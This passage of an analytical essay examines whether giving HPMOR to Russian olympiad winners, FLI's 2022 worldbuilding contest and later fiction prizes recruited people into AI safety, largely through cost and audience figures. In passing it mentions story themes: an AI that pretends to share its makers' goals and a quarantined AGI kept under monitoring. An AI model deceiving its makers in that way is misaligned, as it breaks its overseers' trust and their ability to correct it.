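|---|---|---|
| People who backed the campaign | 11,000 | 52% |
| Russian libraries that asked for them | 2,100 | 10% |
| Olympiad winners | 1,500 | 7% |
| Still in storage | 6,000 | 29% |

So more than half the copies went to people who had paid for them and presumably already liked the novel. Only the giveaway to olympiad winners resembles a trial. These recipients had won national or international contests in mathematics, computing, physics, chemistry or biology, and over 60 were medallists at the IMO or the International Olympiad in Informatics.

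Samin put the average cost of delivering a set at about $5, so delivering the 1,500 olympiad sets cost roughly $7,500. Printing added at most $8 a set, assuming all the campaign's money went to the printer. The total was therefore at most about $20,000, or $13 a student, compared with the $43 Yagudin had budgeted. If the parcel led even one recipient to become an AI safety researcher, the project found that person for less than the fund paid to support Turner.

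Samin's students had to ask for the book, whereas Yagudin's would have received it with their prizes. An announcement, which appeared in English on prog.world as *We give the book "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking"*, invited winners to apply for a copy. It included recommendations from Alexander Panchin, a well-known Russian populariser of science, and Vladimir Bragin, who coaches Moscow's mathematics team. Samin had predicted 800 to 1,000 requests in an earlier post, *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, and eventually received 1,500. But requesting a free book with good reviews is weak evidence of interest in AI risk.

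A better sign is that about 250 of the first 400 recipients also asked for *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's non-fiction book on keeping AI under human control. Samin bought copies for them. Reading non-fiction is the third of the six steps from a story to a research post, and these students had at least asked for a book that would let them take it. But they asked before the parcel came, so the gift can't have caused the request. Some already knew the novel, often because of Samin's earlier efforts to promote it, and others may have accepted every free book on offer.

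Because HPMOR is free online, a printed set can make a difference only to a student who would not otherwise have read it. In Russia that group may be small. Samin says the country's largest broker once advertised the novel to its customers for the New Year. He also thinks nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety came to the field through HPMOR. If he is right, many of them did so without a free printed copy, and the 1,500 students could have done the same.

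Samin thought the novel made people with the students' kind of background more inclined to try to save the world. He agreed with a commenter that most of its effect came from drawing readers to related ideas in a fun way. He did not expect it to teach the students about AI, so someone would then have to tell them about AI risk and how to work on it.

### One email

When a reader of *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* on LessWrong suggested working through Russia's existing institutions, where children might trust the book more, Samin answered that some schools there should have it in their libraries. But he preferred giving copies directly to students, because his group would then have their contact details. Another reader said that singling out talented teenagers "screams 'cult tactic'". Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what was probably humanity's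 most important problem and to be able to work on it if they chose.

By January 2025 the group had used those contact details once, to email some recipients who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented school students. A couple of them became fellows. Samin didn't say how many got the email, so the success rate can't be calculated. Olympiad winners suit such a programme whether or not they have read the novel, and the email may have mattered more than the 2,000-page book because it told them about the fellowship. None of this shows that anyone went on to AI safety research.

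Samin said he had no time to do more and that other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy. He thought most researchers who understood AI risk and spoke Russian would use their time better by going through the list of medallists and offering the promising ones a call than by doing their own alignment work. That is a strong claim, since nobody had yet talked to the students, but spending an hour on each of the 60 or so medallists would take one person only a week and a half. Sending out the 6,000 sets in storage, at $5 each, would cost $30,000 and add 6,000 readers whom nobody had time to write to.

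The lack of follow-up probably made the gift less effective, because a curious student had no one to turn to, and it left the organisers unable to tell how well the gift had worked. If no recruits are known, HPMOR may not recruit olympiad winners, it may have persuaded some who then found nowhere to go, or some may have entered the field without telling Samin. If a few recruits do turn up, they might have entered the field anyway. Samin mentioned a gold medallist from the informatics olympiad who had recently contacted him and was working through ARENA, a course in technical AI safety skills. He didn't say whether this person had received a set, or what they had read first.

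January 2025 was also early to judge the results. By the Open Philanthropy survey's estimate of two to four years, the first recipients would start entering the field at the end of 2024, and many of them were still at school.

### Asking the recipients

The easiest check would be to write to the 1,500 addresses and ask the students to rate the book. The ratings would almost certainly be high, since these students had ordered it and some had already read it. But people who gave up early are less likely to reply. Suppose 300 students replied and gave the novel an average of nine out of ten. If the other 1,200 would have given it five, the average for the whole group would be only 5.8. The response rate therefore matters as much as the score.

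Even if all 1,500 honestly rated HPMOR nine out of ten, that would show only that olympiad winners enjoy it. A student who gives it ten may go to work for a trading firm, and one who can't stand the hero may still follow up an idea in chapter 20 and end up in alignment. It would be more useful to ask whether they had read the novel before the parcel arrived, whether they finished it, what they read next and whether they had applied for any AI safety training. Asking winners who never ordered a set the same questions would give a comparison, but a poor one, because those who ordered were probably more interested to begin with.

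A fairer test would offer the novel only to a randomly chosen half of the eligible winners and follow both halves. Even then, counting how many became researchers could miss a real effect. If one winner in 200 entered AI safety without the offer and one in 100 with it, two groups of 1,500 would yield about seven or eight researchers and 15, a gap that could easily be chance even though the offer had doubled the rate. Many more students will finish a book, answer an email or apply for a course than will become researchers, so a trial of this size would do better to count those actions.

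## The Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest

In January 2022 FLI offered prizes for new imagined worlds, whereas the HPMOR giveaways had sought readers for an existing book. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive vice-president, explained worldbuilding with the example of *Star Wars*, in which travelling faster than light is easy and no robot is much cleverer than a person. FLI asked entrants to apply worldbuilding to the real future and imagine a 2045 in which advanced AI exists and life is good.

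### The rules and the four parts of an entry

*Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), from the Future of Life Institute, explains the contest's ground rules. Entries had to be set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Yelizarova, who managed the contest, described as AI at least as good as a human at every task. In this world, technology is advancing rapidly and AI is transforming one sector after another. The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising fast. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the world is not a dystopia.

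Each entry had four parts that had to fit together. Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year. They wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045. They answered fourteen questions, most in under 250 words, including how their world had kept AGI under control, how it had avoided an arms race, and how long its richest and poorest people lived. They also made one piece that wasn't text, such as a picture, a song or a film of up to five minutes.

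A full entry therefore needed at least 46 invented events and could include about 3,750 words of answers, but no more than 2,000 words of story. Although FLI was paying for fiction, most of what it asked for was closer to an illustrated policy scenario. Readers spend only a few minutes with the characters in one of these worlds, whereas HPMOR follows Harry for more than 660,000 words.

Entries closed on 15 April 2022, and the judges took a month to choose 20 finalists. FLI then put the finalists' worlds online for a month of public voting and comments. The judges considered this feedback when ranking them, so the public could influence only the order of the finalists. FLI had promised the results for 15 June and announced them about two weeks late.

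### Adding up the prizes

FLI listed its prizes when it announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Prize | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Judges' discretionary prizes | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $10,000 |
| All prizes | up to 23 | | up to $70,000 |

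That is much less than the "$100,000+" the Future of Life Institute advertised in the same announcement. In May 2022, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum gave a third figure, "up to $140,000", in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*.

The difference comes from a bonus for teams. Aguirre explained on FLI's podcast that nobody would want a partner if they had to split a prize they could win alone, so FLI raised the prize with team size, doubling it for a team of five. If five-person teams had won every prize, the $70,000 total would have doubled to the $140,000 that IEEE Spectrum reported.

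The $100,000 looks like a rough guess at the likely total payout. If each extra member added a quarter of the base prize, doubling it for a team of five, the total would reach $100,000 with an average winning team of between two and three members. The average team that entered had 2.4. A remark by one of the winners supports this. Jackson Wagner, whose three-person team took a second prize, said he had left his wife off the entry, although she had helped with the art, because listing her would have brought the couple about $10,000 instead of $5,000. On this scale, a second prize for three people is $15,000, or $5,000 each.

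The amount FLI paid depended on who won. The first prize went to one person and one of the second prizes to a team of seven, so the top three entries alone would have cost about $55,000 or more. Even the listed $70,000 was two and a half times what Yagudin had sought for 650 sets of HPMOR.

### What FLI hoped to get

FLI gave four aims in its announcement. It wanted people to think about the future more positively, because films and novels mostly show dystopias. It hoped the entries would suggest policies and projects that it could pursue, and it wanted to find collaborators outside its network. Finally, it wanted to improve its own messages about risk, because it feared that messages that were too vivid and offered no hope could turn people against a technology altogether.

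FLI did not list recruiting technical researchers among the contest's aims. The closest aim was finding collaborators. FLI said it wanted to meet "technical and policy-oriented individuals" it would not otherwise have come across, as well as artists and writers, of whom it knew few. It could have achieved this by meeting engineers and policy analysts who stayed in their existing careers, without adding anyone to the field.

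FLI based the policy aim on its experience with the Augmented Intelligence Summit, a 2019 meeting where 40 or 50 people built a future world under similar rules. Aguirre said the participants came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does. He said the idea led to two published papers, and doubted that he would have thought along those lines without the meeting.

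When FLI launched the contest, it had fixed the prizes but was "still debating" how to reach a larger public. It mentioned working with screenwriters or placing some of the stories in major publications. Yelizarova said that storytelling could convince people that a risk was real or that a future was worth working towards, but the stories would need readers other than the judges to do this.

### The argument over the ground rules

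Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought no honest entry could satisfy the rules. One commenter expected AI far more capable than humans within a couple of years of AGI, followed by a technological singularity, in which change becomes too rapid to foresee what comes next. The commenter therefore thought no story could plausibly show a world that had had AGI for five years and still had a recognisable balance of power between the US, the EU and China. The commenter liked using fiction to explore ideas but worried that these stories would "actively communicate wrong assumptions". Others found it odd to assume that AGI would cause no surprising shift in power.

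Aguirre, who called himself "partly responsible" for the rules, replied that FLI had wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting", so it changed AI and kept most of the rest of the world as it was. He accepted that this was a conservative picture of what AGI could do, but said that a rapid takeoff, a quick jump from AGI to something far beyond it, was not certain. At the time, Metaculus, a site that pools people's forecasts, gave about a 20% chance that the jump would take more than five years. On the podcast he added that it was up to the entrants to resolve the tension between transformative AI and a familiar world, by working out which institutions and events had made that world possible.

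Another commenter tried to show by arithmetic that the rules could hold. In one well-known account of a slow takeoff, the world economy first doubles in eight years, growing about 9% a year, and only later doubles in two. If AGI means the AI that exists when growth reaches 9%, halfway through the eight-year doubling, then four years of that doubling remain, followed by the two-year doubling. The singularity would therefore come more than six years after AGI, and a story could take place before it. A critic replied that even this would severely disrupt world politics.

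The slow-takeoff argument addresses the five-year rule but not the uneasy balance of power, which is harder to defend. Aguirre also conceded a good deal by giving the setting a 20% chance before accounting for peace and a stable balance between three powers. FLI had said that the worlds need not be the most probable ones, so the two sides were partly arguing about what "plausible" means. Aguirre answered the separate worry about misleading readers only by saying that later contests could try more radical assumptions. In the version of the announcement updated on 21 January, FLI explained that the rules were meant to make entrants work out how to avoid wars and upsets as AGI arrived.

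The argument also led to two of the top three entries. Mako Yass, who won first prize, told FLI's podcast that he entered mainly because he had seen people say the requirements were impossible to meet. They "had a really good point, but there were holes in it", he said, and he thought he could get through them. Wagner wrote several long comments defending the rules, then decided he could have used the time to enter.

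### Two winning worlds

Yass described his world, *To Light*, in the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever?*. He accepted the critics' fear that a powerful system might one day start making its own plans and that people would get only one attempt at building it. In his story, researchers develop tests that reveal what an AI predicts will happen. One team reports that its new system predicts human extinction within 50 years of the system's release. The shock leads to a worldwide alliance, whose best thinkers build a safe AGI in secure virtual spaces.

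By 2045 in Yass's story, dove-shaped drones are handing out Bright Moss, a living medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. People can move their minds into a stronger form, everyone owns an equal share of humanity's future resources, and some settlers live in structures around the sun. The drama comes from the few people who refuse the medicine and will die. Yass wasn't sure he had been right to focus on them, because readers could think the group was large.

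A team from the University of Cambridge, which shared second place, imagined a much more orderly future. One AGI system runs from a supercomputer under Antarctica called Core Central, with lesser Cores that look after continents, regions or services such as health. The system is too alien for most people to deal with, so they meet it through Avatars, friendly embodied characters who work as teachers, doctors and therapists. A new United Nations agency checks that the system takes account of many cultures' values. Governments began spending far more on alignment in the late 2020s, which the team made the main reason AGI arrived safely.

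Michael Vassar's team won a third prize by keeping AGI almost entirely out of politics. In *Hall of Mirrors*, the only AGI sits in quarantine and composes music, and the company screens and monitors anyone who hears it. In the Future of Life Institute's *What if narrow AI fractured our shared reality?*, Vassar agreed with the critics, calling it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it well enough to survive.

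### Insiders and newcomers among the winners

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received 144 entries from 352 people in 44 countries, according to its *Worldbuilding competition*. The prize money comes to between $200 and $400 per entrant, compared with the roughly $13 that Samin spent on each olympiad winner. But the entrants gave FLI their work in return, and they must have thought about AI for much longer than an olympiad winner needed to order a free book.

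FLI wanted to hear from people outside its usual circles. The profiles of the 22 people behind six of the eight entries that won first, second or third prizes give a fair idea of whether it did. Insiders here are people who, before entering, worked on AI risk or a closely related subject, or took part in discussion of AI risk around effective altruism and LessWrong. Newcomers are people whose profiles show no such connection, though they may have had one that isn't mentioned.

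| Entry | Prize | Insiders | Newcomers | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Light* | First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Peace Through Prophecy* | Second | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *Core Central* | Second | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| *Hall of Mirrors* | Third | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *Computing Counsel* | Third | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *Crossing Points* | Third | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 9 | 1 |

The Cambridge team's seven members make up more than half of the insiders. They came from two research centres in the same building. Lara Mani, Catherine Richards, Jessica Bland and Clarissa Rios Rojas worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats that could end or cripple civilisation. Henry Shevlin and Beba Cibralic worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and John Burden belonged to both. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) lists all seven. Burden and Shevlin recalled in the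 Future of Life Institute's *What if global challenges led to a more centralized world?* that Mani, who studies how to communicate existential risks, brought the team together.

Vassar had been president of MIRI, and his teammate Matija Franklin was writing a doctorate on AI ethics and alignment. The third member, Bryce Hidysmith, had worked in fashion design, then fortune-telling, then finance and policy research, and could be counted as inside or outside the field. Yass, who lives in Auckland and studied logic, computing and linguistics, was not employed in the field, but he had known about the alignment problem for some time and followed the arguments about it closely enough to be provoked by them.

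The four newcomers on teams led by an insider all joined through friends. Wagner, an aerospace engineer interested in effective altruism, rationalism and forecasting, recruited Holly Oatley, a history teacher and writer he had known since college, and Diana Gurvich, an artist who was friends with his wife, as he explained in the Future of Life Institute's *What if new governance mechanisms helped us coordinate?*. Mark L., a machine-learning expert, said in the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI advisors helped us make better decisions?* that he saw the contest on "an alignment forum". He had spent a couple of years entering rationalist fiction contests on Reddit, and he cited one of Yudkowsky's LessWrong articles when explaining his plot. He persuaded two friends from his weekly art club, a mechanical engineer and a biological anthropologist, to enter for the practice.

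In Rose's survey, too, other people played a part in more than a third of first contacts. FLI's team bonus gave insiders a reason to bring in friends, who would then spend several weeks working on a question about AI. The bonus may have been the contest's most useful feature for recruitment, and its effect didn't depend on anyone reading the finished worlds.

*Crossing Points* is the only clear case of an entry whose whole team came from outside the AI safety community. Its members were three doctoral students in human-computer interaction at the University of Bristol, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh and a civil servant who worked on welfare policy. In the Future of Life Institute episode *What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way?*, two of them explained that a colleague had spotted the contest and the others joined him. The team was not new to AI, since one member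 studied responsible AI and another studied how to control generative models. FLI's description of the episode lists them in second place, but the host says third. The host must be right, because Wagner's team and the Cambridge team won the two second prizes.

The winners are a poor guide to the other entrants. Judges who knew the subject may have preferred people who could write fluently about alignment, and if so, newcomers would have been more common among the 144 entries than among the winners. The other two top entries may also change the balance between newcomers and people who already knew the field, since one came from a trio in Nairobi who imagined "digital nations" that people could join from anywhere.

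The judges' taste may have been close to the Forum's. Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, recommended four of the 20 finalists while the public was still sending in comments. One was his own, which he cheerfully called the best, and the other three, by Yass, the Cambridge team and Vassar, won first, second and third prizes. A random choice of three from the other 19 finalists would include both Yass and the Cambridge team only about once in 57 tries. Wagner may have been a good judge, or his post may have influenced the feedback, but an outsider to these circles would have had a harder time guessing what the panel wanted.

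### Who listened to *Imagine a World*

FLI promoted the winning worlds mainly through *Imagine a World*, a podcast hosted by Guillaume Riesen and released in 2023, more than a year after the contest. Each of its eight episodes covered one of the top eight entries. Riesen interviewed the creators about their ideas and made clear that FLI did not endorse those ideas.

The public play counts are small. Zencastr, a podcast hosting service, has shown 284 plays for the episode on *Computing Counsel* and 241 for *Peace Through Prophecy* on FLI's main feed. On a separate feed for the series, the counts were 78 for *To Light*, 56 for *Crossing Points*, 33 for *Core Central* and 31 for *Hall of Mirrors*. These counts exclude plays in other apps, where most people listen to podcasts, so the real audience was certainly larger, though by an unknown amount.

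Comparing episodes on the same service avoids some of this problem. In 2024 the main-feed version of the Cambridge interview, the Future of Life Institute's *What if global challenges led to more centralization?*, had 64 plays, and two others in the series had 65 and 75. The four ordinary FLI interviews listed next to them, on topics such as AI policy and superintelligence, had between 99 and 129. Three newer episodes, on automating work, preventing a world war and deepfakes, each had more than 4,000. This suggests that FLI's existing followers were less interested in the winning worlds than in its usual interviews.

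Even if the most popular episode had ten listeners elsewhere for every play on Zencastr, it would have reached fewer than 3,000 people. HPMOR had ten times that many reviews by 2017, and few readers of any book write a review. People who heard a podcast about a world may not have read the stories set in it. FLI put the worlds online, but its published statistics count teams, countries, people and finalists, not readers.

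### From imagined worlds to television scripts

FLI also planned to put positive futures on television. It worked with Hollywood, Health & Society, a programme at the University of Southern California that gives film and television writers accurate information for their storylines. In May 2022, the programme's *Call for Script Entries That Envision a Better Future* (2022) invited writers to enter the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, run with FLI and the Writers Guild of America East. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, called it "very much a follow-up initiative" to the worldbuilding contest.

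Writers had to submit the pilot of a 30- or 60-minute comedy or drama series set between 2045 and 2100. A beneficial use of AI was now one of four themes each script had to include, alongside racial equity, action on climate change and progress towards peace, according to Script Magazine's *Hollywood, Health & Society Announces Contest Call for Script Entries*. The organisers pointed writers to the worldbuilding finalists for inspiration, making the connection FLI had talked about at the launch between people who invent worlds and people who know how to tell stories in them.

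Five finalists received $7,500 each, along with mentors and expert advice on revising their scripts, and a grand prize of $20,000 brought the total to $57,500. Hollywood, Health & Society (2022) announced the finalists in October. Oriana Schwindt won the grand prize in April 2023, against nearly 100 entries, for *Merryville*, which Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) described as a murder mystery in a small Pennsylvania town that has been a model of peace and prosperity for 50 years. Like Yass, she built her plot around what goes wrong in a happy society. Commissioners of hopeful fiction can expect such plots, because stories need conflict.

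FLI also gave the University of Southern California $170,000 for the programme, more than the worldbuilding contest could have paid in prizes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Southern California* (2023), the money supported its work on positive futures and on the dangers of nuclear weapons and irresponsible uses of AI, so only part of it can be counted as spending on hopeful stories.

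None of the five finalists' pilots is known to have reached the screen. Studios buy far more pilot scripts than they make, so a contest with five finalists would have been lucky to get even one made. But an unproduced script has almost no readers beyond the judges and the writer's agent. If Blue Sky changed anyone's mind about AI, it most likely changed the minds of the writers, who had to work out what a good use of it might be.

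### What became of the entrants

No entrant is known to have gone into AI safety research because of either contest. The entrants most worth tracking are those from outside the field who spent weeks inventing institutions that could keep AGI safe. Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, a finalist who entered alone, told IEEE Spectrum that the possibility of a world like hers was "a future that I want to fight for". FLI was hoping for this kind of reaction, but she made the remark while the judges were still ranking the finalists, and it does not mention a career.

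Another entrant, Julian Dreiman, had held a student fellowship in ethics, and Santa Clara University's *Former Hackworth Fellow Envisions the Future of AI* described the contest as a chance for him to explore why AGI interested him. He admired FLI as an influential think tank. If he later works on AI risk, the fellowship will be as plausible a cause as the contest.

All seven Cambridge researchers had jobs working on AI or existential risk before they entered, and Franklin was already writing his doctorate. Counting how many of the 22 winners work in those fields today could therefore credit the contest with recruits it didn't make. Only the nine newcomers, and perhaps Hidysmith, could count as recruits. At the recruitment rates that seem realistic for any story or contest, the most likely number of the nine to become researchers is zero.

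The other 330 entrants would be more informative. The Open Philanthropy survey's estimate implies that anyone the contest drew into the field should be known there by about now. FLI knew who entered and could ask them what they did before 2022 and what they do now. It could also compare the finalists with the entrants who only just missed the list. The two groups were probably similar in ability and interest, so if the finalists had moved into the field more often, the recognition and prize money would be a plausible reason. The comparison would require little more than an email, though it would be crude with only 20 finalists.

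FLI has kept up some of this work. Its list of projects on positive futures includes a worldbuilding course on designing scenarios for 2035, which Foresight ran in San Francisco in February 2025. Unlike a prize, a course lets newcomers meet people who work on the subject. But FLI's next creative contest, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), offered $70,000 for material on the risks of advanced AI and had no rule against dystopia.

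## Other fiction prizes: what they paid for and who read the results

FLI's worldbuilding contest had one predecessor, a writing contest that the Centre for Effective Altruism ran on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, and at least five successors by mid-2026.

| Contest | Year | Funder | Money | Entries | Judges | Where the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing Contest | 2021 | Centre for Effective Altruism; Owen Cotton-Barratt, a donor | $22,000 | Up to about 175 | A journalist, three writers of online fiction, the organiser | Effective Altruism Forum |
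| AI Fables | 2023 | Donations | $3,000 | 33 to 40 | The organisers | Effective Altruism Forum |
| Superintelligence Imagined | 2024 | FLI | $70,000 | Over 180 | Nine people, mostly from communications, technology and the arts | FLI's website and newsletter |
| Keep the Future Human | 2025 | FLI | Over $100,000 | Over 300 | Anthony Aguirre and FLI colleagues | FLI's website, the winners' own channels |
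| Write Before Midnight | 2025 | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Unknown | Unknown | Kim Stanley Robinson, novelist | The *Bulletin*'s magazine |
| Unslop | 2026 | Hyperstition, an AI fiction project | At least $100 of computing per semi-finalist | Over 100 | A panel including the essayist Gwern | Hyperstition's website |

The 2021 figure of 175 is an upper limit, because the organiser reported about 35 entries for each of the five judges, and some judges may have read the same entries. FLI accepted work in any medium in 2024 and 2025, so only part of its money went to stories.

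### A contest modelled on HPMOR

Gertler (2021) announced the first of these prizes in *EA Forum Creative Writing Contest* and argued that stories had helped effective altruism grow from its beginning. One of his four examples was HPMOR, which he said had introduced many readers to AI risk and good habits of reasoning. The others were short pieces, including Peter Singer's essay about a drowning child and Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant".

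Gertler wanted work that people could finish in one sitting. Most "rational fiction", his term for stories about people who solve problems by thinking clearly, spreads its ideas over dozens of chapters, and he thought few newcomers would spend that long on it. This was an odd lesson to draw from HPMOR, whose length gave Yudkowsky many chances to point readers to workshops. Gertler did hope for stories that could end by inviting readers to join one of the Centre's online courses, much as HPMOR sent its readers to the Sequences.

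AI risk was only one of his five suggested subjects. He asked for a story catchy enough to replace paperclips as "the scenario everyone associates with AI risk". Jackson Wagner, who later won a second prize in FLI's worldbuilding contest, doubted that anyone could do it. He compared the paperclip story to a Zen koan, because it sounds insane until the listener sees that an intelligent machine can have any goal at all. More realistic plots resemble familiar films about evil robots or genies who grant wishes too literally, so audiences can miss the technical point. Wagner thought the field had more need of well-made, medium-length stories for people who had already heard the paperclip story.

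The $10,000 first prize went to *The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing*, a fantasy about a witch who refuses to let Death take her. The story did not offer a new way to picture AI risk.

### The people who saw the 2021 entries

Gertler advertised the contest through all the Centre's channels, to writers he admired and to Reddit's rational fiction community. His four fellow judges came from much the same circles. Kelsey Piper wrote for Future Perfect, the section of the news site Vox that covers effective altruism's concerns, and Alexander Wales, Daystar Eld and Alicorn wrote fiction that rationalists read. Entrants at first had to post their work on the Forum, where most readers already knew what effective altruism was.

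Some members thought even this was too public. One worried that newcomers who expected serious discussion would find "a strange version of AO3", a large archive of fan fiction. Gertler called the member's suggestion to label contest entries a solid idea, and proposed hiding the stories from newcomers by default. Another commenter asked why anyone would hide a fun event from new people. If Gertler had adopted the setting, only established members, who least needed an introduction, would have seen the stories by default.

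On the EA Forum's *Creative Writing Contest* page, the winning story has 378 points and 47 comments. The next entry has 109 points, and the contest announcement has 149. Points are a poor measure of reach, because members' votes carry different weights and many readers never vote, but they show that a good story could hold Forum readers' attention.

### Why professional writers hesitated

Gertler had not foreseen that the posting rule would make losing entries harder to sell. WSCFriedman, a science fiction and fantasy writer who supported the contest, explained that magazines pay for the right to publish a story first, and that anything a search engine can find counts as published. After that, only a few magazines will consider the story, and they usually pay about a seventh as much. A writer who lost the contest would therefore be worse off than one whom a magazine had turned down, who could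 still offer other magazines the right to publish the story first.

Gertler replied that besides a few excellent stories, he wanted members to visit the Forum regularly, read the new entries and comment on them. He offered to let losing writers take their posts down. Friedman answered that publishers count a story as published even if it appeared once in an obscure magazine that sold ten copies. Another commenter said that hiding the earlier posting from a magazine would be close to fraud. A third said they probably wouldn't enter without a private option.

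On 1 October, nearly three weeks after the launch, Gertler opened a private submission form. Friedman used it to send two stories, and several eventual winners also used it, including the first-prize winner. That writer might have entered anyway, but the original rule gave everyone who hoped to sell their work a reason not to enter that people writing only for the Forum did not have.

Gertler also offered $150 to anyone who nominated an existing story by someone else that went on to win. He first suggested that people copy the full text to the Forum. Stewart Baker, a member of a professional association of science fiction writers, warned that this could cause legal trouble for authors if magazines still held exclusive rights to their stories, and Gertler changed the rule to require permission.

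Gertler expected the Centre to share the winning stories on social media and in its newsletter, and perhaps to use some in its courses. He no longer worked there when he announced the results, and he left the details to his successor. One reader offered up to $1,500 to help volunteers record the stories as audio.

### AI Fables

Daystar Eld, one of the 2021 judges, ran a contest devoted to AI two years later. *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* (2023) asked for stories of about 6,000 words or fewer that each conveyed something true about AI. Suggested topics included the difficulty of seeing inside a neural network, the way an arms race can produce a result nobody wants, and an AI that pretends to share its makers' goals. The stories were meant to help readers understand these problems and cope with their feelings about them, without preaching. Rough drafts were welcome.

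This time writers could enter by private message from the start and keep their first publication rights. They clearly liked the option, but it left Forum members with less to read. When an early entrant who had posted a story publicly wondered why nobody else seemed to be taking part, Daystar Eld replied that several others had entered, all privately. The entrant then asked to do the same.

Richard Ngo, who already worked in AI safety, won the $1,500 first prize with *The King and the Golem*, a story about how hard it is to know that anything deserves trust. The second prize went to Alexander Wales, who had been a judge alongside Daystar Eld in 2021. The organisers said they had also heard from people new to fiction and people new to AI, but two of the top three winners were not newcomers. Wales's story was not public when they announced the results. The announcement got 39 points and no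 comments.

In September 2023, while the contest was still open, the organisers held a writers' retreat that produced about 21 more stories and scripts, more than half as many as the whole contest drew. They planned an anthology of stories from both. One entrant, who had written a series of short comic scripts, contacted the YouTube channel Rational Animations about turning them into videos.

### FLI's later contests

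The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to reach a wider audience. Its *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) got 17 points and no comments on the Forum, but the art publication FAD Magazine also carried the call for entries. FLI could present the winners to its more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers.

The Future of Life Institute's contest asked entrants to explain what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000, then added a $20,000 grand prize because Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* so impressed the judges. The nine judges included the institute's communications director, Google's head of compliance for hardware and a strategist who had run the media campaign for a Facebook whistleblower. None was a novelist or a fiction editor. They scored entries on how well they conveyed the risks, how accurate and plausible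 they were, and how easily they could spread, but not on artistic quality.

The six prizes went to a film, a set of imaginary magazine covers, two explanatory videos, a graphic novel and *The Great Plan*, a multimedia piece about a president's popular scheme that nobody quite understands. The only short story on the honours list, *Beyond Control*, got an honourable mention and no money. Judges repeatedly complained about length. One struggled to stay engaged with an 80-minute animated film, and another marked down a 34-minute video as less accessible. By comparison, HPMOR takes about 44 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

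FLI's publishing rule was the opposite of the one that caused trouble in 2021. Entrants had to keep their work unpublished until the results came out. After that, anything FLI featured on its site had to be free to read there, and every entrant gave FLI a permanent, royalty-free licence to distribute the work. These terms are a much bigger sacrifice for a writer who hopes to sell the story to a publisher than for a video-maker who relies on free views.

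Dr Waku, who makes YouTube videos about AI, won a prize in the contest for an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. He told the Future of Life Institute that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition.

In 2025 FLI narrowed the subject to a single essay, *Keep the Future Human*, in which Anthony Aguirre argues against building AGI and superintelligence. According to Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, entrants were to make something that spread his ideas and moved people to act. FLI advised them to spend two or three hours reading the essay first, although a finished entry could take no more than 20 minutes to get through. If one person behind each of the 300 entries followed this advice, they spent at least 600 hours on the essay in total. For those new to the subject, this reading was the third of the six steps from a story to a research post,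 and they took it before writing anything.

FLI also gave a $30 shopping voucher to anyone who brought in another entrant, whether or not the new entrant knew anything about AI. Unlike the 2022 team bonus, the voucher didn't require the two people to work together.

The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reported five grand prizes of $10,000. Three went to games, one to an animated video, and one to a short story, Vaibhav Jain's *The Button*, about an alignment researcher at a leading AI company who is terrified that her company will win the race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) printed seven stories in its January issue, which Kim Stanley Robinson chose for its Write Before Midnight contest. Its readers were probably new to effective altruism's fiction, but few would have needed persuading that technology could threaten civilisation, since the magazine exists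 to warn about that threat.

### The circulation argument

One commenter on the AI Fables announcement feared that the stories would never leave effective altruist blogs, either because their style would put off outsiders or because nobody would try to show them to anyone else. A writer who had placed in both the 2021 contest and FLI's worldbuilding contest, presumably Wagner, shared the worry. He wrote that even winning stories don't circulate much by default, and that the real impact would come from one story going viral outside the movement, which is very hard to write on purpose.

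He advised starting with something that had already spread, such as an essay by Yudkowsky or a popular tweet, and improving it with better writing, pictures or video. He was putting most of his effort into Rational Animations, which often adapts essays. But he didn't think the contest was a waste, because writing stories is fun and $3,000 was not much to pay for a chance at the next viral one.

Daystar Eld agreed with the worry and hoped that a good enough collection could reach the public through a publisher, as audiobooks or as animations. Another commenter asked whether new stories were needed, since writers had been producing fiction about artificial minds since *Frankenstein* in 1818. He also estimated that a few hundred people would watch a video he tweeted about, but fewer than ten would read a short story. Daystar Eld said the organisers had considered an anthology that mixed older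 stories with new ones. The commenter had already given the best reason to commission new stories, which is that most older fiction predates the last 10 or 20 years of thinking about AI safety.

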